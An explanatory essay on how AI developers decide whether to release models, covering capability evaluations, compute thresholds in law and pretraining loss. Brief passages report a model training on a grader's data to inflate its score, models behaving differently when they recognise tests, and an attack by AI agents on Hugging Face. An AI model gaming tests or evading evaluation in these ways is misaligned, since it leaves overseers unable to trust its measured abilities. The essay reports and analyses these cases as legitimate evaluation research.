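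Uplift trials were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies and credited only Anthropic with running one, but Ho and Berg also mention a text-based trial that Meta ran for Llama 3.

In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model and then judge how useful it was. They can explore more of the path to a weapon than a fixed task covers, but the result is an opinion. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which reports on the model's abilities and safety, describes an exercise with more than a dozen experts. Several noticed that the model helped them most in the areas they knew least about. One pointed out that this might partly be an illusion, since people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field.

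Developers weigh all this evidence by judgement rather than by formula. At Anthropic, specialists write up the evidence, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides whether the model has crossed the line. OpenAI and Meta also make the final decision about their own models.

### Why it gets harder to show that an ability is absent

Anthropic divided its tests of Opus 4 into two kinds. Any dangerous model should pass a rule-out test, so failure suggests that the model is below the threshold. Only a dangerous model should pass a rule-in test, so success suggests that the model has crossed the threshold. Most of the tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests are harder to build and usually involve human trials.

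A model that cannot answer questions about a laboratory procedure probably cannot coach a novice through it. One that can answer them may still be a poor coach, and the novice may still lack equipment, patience or steady hands. *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* argues that in nearly all such tests, an AI that fails is probably safe, but one that succeeds is not clearly dangerous.

A rule-out test works well while models fail it. Once their scores are too high to be reassuring, the test is saturated. It can no longer show that a model is below the threshold, and it wasn't designed to show that a model has crossed it. Ho and Berg found that on most public biology benchmarks, models went from below expert level in early 2023 to clearly above it by mid-2025. Opus 4's predecessor had already beaten the experts on the Virology Capabilities Test.

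Companies write harder tests, but a harder test can rule out danger only if every dangerous model would do well on it. Suppose a novice needs no more help than a competent graduate student could give. A model might fail a test of original scientific research and still be able to give that help, so failing the test wouldn't show whether it could help novices. A rule-out test that is too hard measures a different ability from the one in the threshold.

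Anthropic stopped treating its tests of whether a model could automate AI research as evidence that a model was below its threshold, because Mythos Preview beat the top human level on every task, as the models just before it had. It relied mainly on the Responsible Scaling Officer's view, based on staff experience, that the model was not close to replacing researchers. It also surveyed 18 staff. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had with the previous model, but did not hold one this time. It may well be right, but a company should probably check such a suspicion when it wants the number to be low.

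Anthropic says that its judgements of capability are becoming more subjective. An outside post, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that the verdict on a later model's biological risk relied heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human work.

### Elicitation and why a score is a lower bound

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers didn't bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out that ability. Testers can write better instructions, add tools such as web search, allow more attempts or computing time, remove the model's refusals, or train it further on the subject. They can also improve the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task.

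A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold, the software around it. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.6 speed up a piece of code, and treated a 200-fold speed-up as equivalent to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one as equivalent to forty. The model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold and a 427-fold one with an experimental scaffold, which put it either below the eight-hour mark or well above the forty-hour mark. Simple mistakes can also lower a score. Anthropic found a bug that had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could otherwise take in at once, but its earlier conclusions stood when it reran the tests.

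People who run capability tests describe a score as a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that completing a task proves that a model has the ability. A failure proves only that the model failed with the tools and instructions it was given. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) calls this point a commonplace of AI evaluation. A claim that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the testers' effort to get the model to do it. Outside testers of Mythos Preview found that its results on hacking tasks kept improving up to the limit on how much text it could process, and they expected that it would have scored higher with a higher limit.

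It also matters whether testers report the average attempt or the best one. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 0.45 out of 1, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic counted the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average, because an attacker who could not tell which answer was right would not benefit from having 30. This seems fair for biology, but in hacking an attacker can often see whether an attempt worked, so the best result is more relevant. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) recommends using a few long, realistic tasks to find the best a model can do. With so few tasks, testers can step in when an agent gets stuck on something irrelevant, which is impractical over hundreds of short tasks.

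Even a lower bound on a model's test score can overstate how dangerous the model is. Benchmarks leave out many of the complications of real work, so a model may do better on them than it would for a real attacker. Models also cheat on tests. In one forecasting task, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on it. Anthropic excluded that result, but a less careful tester would have recorded an ability that the model had not shown. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and *EvalDetectBench* (2026) found that frontier models can distinguish tests from real use with accuracy well above chance.

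### How much a clean result is worth

Even a fairly good test leaves some doubt, and how much depends partly on how common dangerous models are. Suppose that 10 per cent of models at some stage of development are dangerous, and that the test misses 20 per cent of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the safe ones.

Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and the test clears 20 of them. It also clears 810 of the 900 safe models. That makes 830 cleared models, of which 20 are dangerous. The chance that a cleared model is dangerous is therefore

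0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.02 / 0.83 = 2.4%

Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent, which is useful but doesn't rule out danger. A flag doesn't prove danger either, since 80 of the 170 flagged models (47 per cent) are dangerous.

Whether 2.4 per cent is low enough depends partly on whether the developer can withdraw the model if the test was wrong. A developer cannot withdraw open weights once they are published, so the risk accumulates with each release. If developers published the weights of thirty cleared models, and the errors were independent, there would be about a 52 per cent chance that at least one was dangerous.

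A cleared model is also more likely to be dangerous as models improve, even if the test stays just as accurate. Once half of all new models are dangerous, a cleared model has an 18 per cent chance of being dangerous (0.10 / 0.55). A developer that keeps relying on the same test because it has worked so far would overlook this growing risk.

Repeating the test helps only if the second test's errors differ from the first's. Two independent tests with these error rates would reduce the original 2.4 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. But if both miss a model because the same team used the same weak scaffold, the second adds almost nothing. The miss rate is the least certain number in the calculation, because it depends on elicitation and nobody has a collection of known dangerous models on which to measure it.

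A saturated test flags every model, so a flag does not change the probability that a model is dangerous.

### gpt-oss: testing the worst case

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) criticised the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses dangerous requests, because attackers can retrain an open model until it stops refusing. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget of a million dollars or more, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. They then trained the larger version of gpt-oss as such an attacker might, aiming for the most capable versions they could get in biology and in hacking.

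OpenAI compared the results with those of o3, a hosted model it had judged to be below its High threshold, and of three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

Retraining made a clear difference in biology. On written questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat the expert level of about 20 per cent. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed this capability. The retrained version fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and about three to five points better than DeepSeek's model with web access.

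The retraining did little to improve hacking ability. Scores on professional-level competition puzzles rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, which require chaining many steps together, every model scored zero unless it had hints. The failures came mostly from general weaknesses, such as giving up too early or managing time badly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker working on a private copy of some software might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

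OpenAI decided to publish the model's weights partly because researchers concluded that the release might add a little to what people could already do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier.

This was a much better test than measuring refusals, though the researchers acknowledged its limits. Their training data were small and patchy, their scaffolds were basic, and they did not try restoring the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. All of this could have made gpt-oss look weaker than it can become, which could matter a lot because others can go on improving the published weights for years. The researchers also did not retrain the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look like more of an advance than it was. That error does not matter much for the decision to release, because it exaggerates the case against releasing.

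The argument also relies on OpenAI's earlier judgment that o3 was below High. Retrained gpt-oss performed roughly at or below o3's level, so it was below High too. If OpenAI had misjudged o3, it would have misjudged gpt-oss in the same way. By then OpenAI was already treating a newer hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so there was not much margin left below the threshold. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

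### Claude Opus 4: acting without a verdict

Three months earlier, Anthropic had a model that it could not clear. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, defined sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use weapons of mass destruction. The biological results for Opus 4 were mixed:

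| Test | Level set for concern | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with human participants | Acceptable up to 2.8 times the control group's score, significant extra risk from 5 times | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the ability out, above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72% |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it, as was the previous model |
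| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four parts | Human level on three |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans. The control group, which had only the internet, averaged 25 per cent, while the group that also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed averaged 63 per cent. Every plan contained at least one critical failure.

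The ratio of 2.53 was below the limit of 2.8, so on a strict reading Anthropic could have declared this test passed, but it decided that the result was too close to the limit. The uncertainty in the control group's average supports that decision. Anthropic gave the average as 25 per cent plus or minus 13, and the ratio would have reached 2.8 if the average had been 22.5 per cent. The groups were too small for the trial to distinguish an acceptable result from a worrying one.

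Ho and Berg noticed a different problem with the upper limit. Five times a control score of 25 per cent is 125 per cent, so unless the marking allowed scores above 100, no model could have reached the level that Anthropic associated with significant extra risk. The trial could therefore hardly have shown that Opus 4 posed such a risk, though it could perhaps have shown that the model did not.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards although it had not yet determined whether the model needed them. Its policy called for the stricter level when a model reached a capability threshold, and also when Anthropic had not shown that the model was far enough below it. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said that "we at least feel it's close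 enough that we can't rule it out".

A rule like this is triggered when a developer cannot show that a model is safe, so it still works when the rule-out tests saturate. Meta's provisional High rating in cybersecurity works in a similar way. Ho and Berg found no strong evidence that the models of the time could enable amateurs to make bioweapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified because the evidence could not rule out that possibility either.

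The precaution also caused fairly little disruption. The safeguards included filters that block a narrow range of requests about weapons, and tighter security around the weights. Customers could still use Opus 4, and Anthropic could relax the safeguards if later tests showed that the model didn't need them. A developer planning to publish weights has no such middle option between releasing a model and withholding it.

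### Claude Mythos Preview: a decision outside the policy

By April 2026, Anthropic's standard hacking tests were almost too easy to measure further progress. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic used from Cybench, a public benchmark, in all ten attempts at each. It scored 83 per cent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software from a description, while Opus 4.6 scored 67 per cent.

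Anthropic therefore looked at what the model could do with real programs. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Outside testers reported that the model completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. The network had no active defenders, and the model failed another simulation involving computers that run industrial equipment.

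Tests of hacking ability have produced much stronger evidence than any of the biology tests. A tester can let a model try to break into software in a closed environment, and a success demonstrates the ability directly. Nobody can safely do the same with a pathogen, so judgments about biological capability will probably keep relying on proxies for some time.

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, saying that the skills that help defenders find and repair flaws could also speed up attacks if everyone had them. It gave the model, for security work only, to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic wanted safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs before it released models of this class widely, and it planned to try the safeguards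 first on a less capable model.

A footnote in the system card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Anthropic's assessment under that policy had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Anthropic was unsure whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people make known biological weapons, but applied strong safeguards anyway, much as it had with Opus 4. It judged that the model could not give comparable help with new biological weapons. The expert red team's median rating of the model's help was 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, and no expert gave it a 4. Anthropic would have taken 4s from a third of the experts as a sign that the model could help to that degree with new weapons.

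In one of the clearest recent cases of a developer withholding a model, Anthropic had not set a trigger in advance. It saw what the model could do and judged that general release would be unwise. That judgement looks sensible, and a policy that allowed no such discretion would have been worse. But outsiders could not have predicted the decision from Anthropic's policy, which would not have stopped less cautious managers from releasing the model.

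The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months. In June 2026, Anthropic released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the relevant safeguards lifted, available only to a few trusted partners.

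## Training compute as the trigger

A developer can test what a model does only after paying to train it. But it knows the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training) before it starts, because it has to reserve the chips. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States already use this figure in their AI rules, and a developer could also use it to decide when to stop publishing or releasing. However, better methods keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires, and some frontier models now fall below the main American threshold.

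### Counting the operations

For a language model, the usual estimate is

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters (roughly, the weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text that the model reads in training. To process one token, the network uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

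Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published as open weights in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is therefore

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

A company that has booked its chips can also estimate training compute from the hardware before training begins. About 16,000 chips, each doing some 400 trillion useful operations a second, would perform about 3.8 × 10^25 operations in roughly 69 days.

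If a model uses only some of its weights for each token, the formula should count only those weights. The formula covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning needs a separate count because the model generates many trial answers as well as learning from them. Outsiders often know neither *N* nor *D* for a closed model, so they have to guess from hardware and prices.

### What the laws require

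The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, although the developer can argue that its model does not. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

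California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) uses a limit ten times higher. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. Developers that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks (those of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage) and publish a report on each model they release. Smaller developers above the compute limit must provide only a high-level report. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

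New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank AEI, says all three state laws focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

None of these limits bans a release by itself. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model, but only on the basis of the risk it finds, regardless of how much compute was used in training. California leaves even more to the companies. SB 53 sets no particular standards for what they disclose, according to the Assembly's analysis. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies ways to check their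 claims.

Even the duty to report incidents has its own threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet that threshold. Regulators can therefore use a legal compute limit to identify which developers to watch, but the decision to withhold a model still depends on something else, usually the developer's own capability threshold.

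### The argument in 2024

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue for using compute as a first filter because more compute has tended to produce more capable models, and because compute is easier to measure than most other inputs to AI. They treat it as one tool among several, alongside capability evaluations and risk estimates. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly says that compute thresholds are popular with lawmakers because they help identify possibly dangerous systems in advance, though imperfectly.

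A numerical threshold also leaves less room for argument than a word like "substantially". A company and a regulator might dispute which operations to count, but once they agree on a total, they can't disagree about whether it is above 10²⁶.

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued against such thresholds in the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed limits are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. One of her reasons was that a limit on training compute ignores how much users can improve a model's answers by using more computation when they run it.

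Supporters of compute rules accepted that the relationship between compute and capability would weaken. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which makes the general case for regulating AI through computing power, predicted that better hardware and software would erode many such measures over time. The disagreement was partly about how quickly this would happen. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by a third each year, it would take almost six years to fall tenfold, and lawmakers could probably keep up. Evidence since then suggests a much faster decline.

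### How fast the requirement falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the rate from public test results. They first placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on which a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the difficulty of the test. They then assumed that

*A* = *k* × ln *F* + *b*

where *A* is the model's ability, *F* is its training compute, *k* is how much extra compute helps, and *b* is the quality of the methods. To separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had built in the same way. Three generations of Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models at any time, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed ability therefore falls each year by a factor of

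*e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because *k* is. The second Llama generation alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, and Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold one, which the researchers distrusted but had no strong reason to exclude. Their full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. Their central estimate was ninefold for the models with the best methods, rather than the most capable models. They also assumed, without enough data to check, that the gain is the same for small and large training runs.

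Suppose that a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today. At sixfold a year, the requirement after *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = 10²⁶ / 6^*t*

After one year this is about 1.7 × 10²⁵. It reaches 10²⁵ when 6^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. The result changes less than one might expect across the more plausible rates:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after one year | Time until 10²⁵ is enough |
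|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 20 months |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| Ninefold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 13 months |
| Twentyfold | 5 × 10²⁴ | 9 months |

At any of these rates, if a legislature sets a limit at the compute now needed for a dangerous ability, that limit will be far too high within two years. A fixed limit that a developer set for itself would have the same problem. The compute needed will fall later for developers that don't know the newest methods.

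This gives a developer a reason to be careful about publishing methods, because a paper that reduces the compute needed for training does so for everyone who reads it. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a proposed international agreement called Plan A, which assumes instead that developers could safely publish better algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. If a dangerous model needs ever fewer chips, inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters and will probably miss one eventually.

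### Frontier models under the limit

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that some very capable models already fell below the American limit. 机器之心 reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish said most of the Claude models released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many used far fewer. According to the LessWrong post, the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

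McCandlish made the statement alongside Kaplan (2026), who published the company's record of pretraining loss, a possible alternative to compute, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms, which have driven most of the recent growth in capability. In the data Ho and colleagues studied, better algorithms accounted for perhaps half of the growth. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3.

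Kaplan also expects that a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because running experiments, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data all use a lot of it. A company's total compute may therefore remain a fair guide to what it can build, even if the size of a single training run does not.

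"Most" allows for exceptions, and the statement does not name the models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on the LessWrong post, thought Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that methods developed since would reduce this to about 10²⁶ for a model of the same ability. If those guesses are right, the limit still covers the strongest models, but only narrowly. Nesov had also estimated that Anthropic's earlier Opus models used far more compute than the limit, and lowered that estimate after the announcement. The original estimate was several times too high even though Nesov follows these models closely, so regulators can't rely on outside estimates to determine which developers have exceeded a threshold.

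California's law reduces the problem slightly because it applies to developers. A single training run above 10²⁶ operations brings the whole company under the law, although the duties tied to a particular frontier model might still not cover its smaller models. A developer that keeps every run below the limit is not covered, however capable its models become.

### Capability that the count misses

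Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without a matching increase in total compute. OpenAI put unusually large resources into pretraining GPT-4.5, which it released in early 2025. Ho and colleagues gave that model 2.09 on their scale, below the 2.29 they gave o3-mini, a much smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step. A limit set between the two models' training compute would have caught the weaker model and missed the stronger one. California's count includes reinforcement learning, but that does not solve the problem, because reinforcement learning can add far more ability per operation than ordinary pretraining does.

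Users can also add capability by letting the model reason for longer, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. Running Llama 3.1 405B takes about two operations per weight for each token, or 8.1 × 10¹¹ operations per token. A thousandth of its training compute could therefore generate about 47 billion tokens, enough for a very large number of attempts at one problem.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that using more computation to run a model trained below a compute limit could lift it to the level of models above the limit. But returns tend to level off until researchers find better ways to use the extra computation, so an old model might waste most of a hundred-thousandfold increase. Regulators could try to add this computation to the training total, but the sum would depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself. The developer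 of a hosted service can cap how much computation each customer uses. It can't do this with open weights, and it has to decide whether to release them without knowing how much computation future users will be able to afford.

Distillation trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The smaller model gets some of the benefit of the larger one's training, but its own compute total does not include that training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that distillation can produce comparable abilities with much less compute, possibly below a legal limit. It also notes that fine-tuning typically takes less than one per cent of the compute used in pretraining. A team that fine-tunes an open-weight model on a dangerous subject would therefore hardly change the model's compute total, even if it changed what the model can do.

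Lawmakers could base the trigger on spending instead. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* describes a Michigan bill that has no compute threshold and covers any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. This would cover a rich company that keeps each training run small, and many of its distilled models. But it would not cover a small team that fine-tunes another developer's open weights.

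### Lowering the limit

Lawmakers can respond by lowering the limit as methods improve. According to 机器之心, Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a limit of 10²⁵ for large developers. Its disclosure supports that position. David Sacks, who formerly advised the Trump administration on AI, objects that small companies would bear the cost. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that a draft bill with that limit "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

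EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed limit. Anthropic's disclosure two days later suggested a much smaller gap for its own models. Most of its models that year used less than ten times the limit, and some may have been below it.

Sacks is still right that a low limit would catch many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10²⁵. Lowering the limit from 10²⁶ to the European figure of 10²⁵ would therefore roughly double the number of models covered. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, a limit that starts at 10²⁶ would have to drop to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years to keep covering that ability, which would bring in still more models.

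Many of the extra models caught by a lower limit would be harmless. The limit has to be set for the most efficient developer, who will reach the dangerous ability with the least compute. A developer whose methods are a year behind would need six times as much compute to match the leader's results. If both used the same amount of compute, the lower limit would catch both models, although only the leader's might be dangerous.

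Whether that matters depends on what developers must do when a model crosses the limit. It would be absurd to withhold 165 models because of their training compute, but asking their developers to run some cheap tests seems reasonable. If this first filter catches a harmless model, the developer only has to run those tests, whereas if it misses a dangerous one, nobody may look for the danger at all. This favours a low limit that triggers light duties.

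Lawmakers can also use a revenue test to exempt small companies, as California does for its heaviest duties. This answers much of Sacks's objection. A revenue test works less well for open weights, because a company can give away a dangerous model while earning almost nothing.

The law would also have to change quickly. Legislators removed the California Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, according to the Assembly's later analysis of the bill, and replaced it with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first is due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the legislature must then pass any change. Even if it did so immediately every year, a sixfold decline would leave the limit up to six times too high just before each revision.

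The reviewers may also feel pressure in the other direction. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review mainly as a protection against "scope creep", since cheaper computing will push more developers over a fixed limit. Both this concern and Anthropic's are justified, because as chips get cheaper and methods improve, a fixed limit covers more models that are no longer exceptional and misses more of the exceptional ones.

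A developer that sets a compute trigger for itself has a somewhat easier task, because it doesn't need one figure that suits every company, it knows how efficient its methods are, and it can revise the figure before each training run. For example, it could order a new round of tests whenever a planned run would use more "effective compute" (raw compute adjusted for better methods) than the last fully tested run.

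## Early signs in training loss, capability indexes and AI research

Even effective compute measures what a developer puts into a model, not what the model can do. A developer could instead watch a leading indicator, a measurement that changes before a dangerous ability appears. To be useful for a switch, the indicator should change early enough for the developer to test, decide and act. Two models with the same reading should be about equally dangerous, and it should be hard for a developer to change the reading without changing what the model can do. If several developers want to share a limit, a reading should also mean the same thing at each company.

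No indicator that developers now discuss meets all four requirements. Pretraining loss changes earliest, but it leaves out much of what makes recent models capable.

### Pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. Its loss measures how little probability it gave to the tokens that did come next:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

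Here *N* is the number of tokens in the text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i* after processing the earlier ones. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Developers measure loss on text they kept out of training, so a model can't score well from memory. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, *e*^*L*. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. A loss of 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 is about 2.1.

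OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers adopt loss as a shared measure of progress. He argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. If so, loss measures the source of a model's abilities, and later training mostly draws them out. The abilities that Pachocki associates with each level of loss appear in the account by 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*:

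| Loss | Model | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Later models | Major new abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| 0.76 | The model that began producing major mathematical results | Solutions to problems that had long been open |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Expected next | New abilities that nobody yet knows how to test for |

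Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until they had reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. One milestone might be a better tool for monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

Training loss is an early sign because a developer knows it by the end of pretraining, before most of the reinforcement learning. Kaplan agrees that it helps to forecast how strong a pretrained model will be. It gives less warning when loss is falling faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to figures OpenAI provided to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76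 to 0.70 would take 33 months at the earlier rate and less than five at the recent one.

The same fall in loss can also mean different things depending on how close the loss is to its lowest possible value. All text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, which sets a floor on the loss, and Pachocki acknowledges that nobody knows how high that floor is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38 per cent of the removable error if the floor is 0.6, but only 13 per cent if it is 0.3. He expects small falls in loss near the floor to bring large gains in ability.

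The table was also compiled after the fact. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers can therefore treat 0.70 as a sign that something new may be coming, but they can't yet tell from it whether to worry about biology, hacking or neither.

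### Why Anthropic objects to a limit on loss alone

Kaplan replied to Pachocki twelve days later. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but he gave three reasons why loss alone is a poor limit.

The clearest is that loss doesn't register what reinforcement learning adds. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures that Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index (a higher score means a more capable model):

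| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used much more reinforcement learning on o1 and o3, which reason step by step, than on GPT-4o. The losses of all three are almost identical, yet o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger o3. A compute limit could have had much the same effect. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

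Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on what a model can do, but not an upper bound. OpenAI's record supports this. Mowshowitz notes that the loss of its models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the models improved a great deal. A developer that relied on loss during those years would have had almost no warning of what reasoning models could do.

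Some evidence on how much progress would continue under a limit on loss comes from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and estimated how their scores on a public capability index depended on loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall. About 52 per cent of the progress would therefore have continued without any improvement in loss, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov doubts that the result fully applies to closed models. A real limit would also give developers a reason to put more effort into everything except pretraining, so it would probably slow them by less than half.

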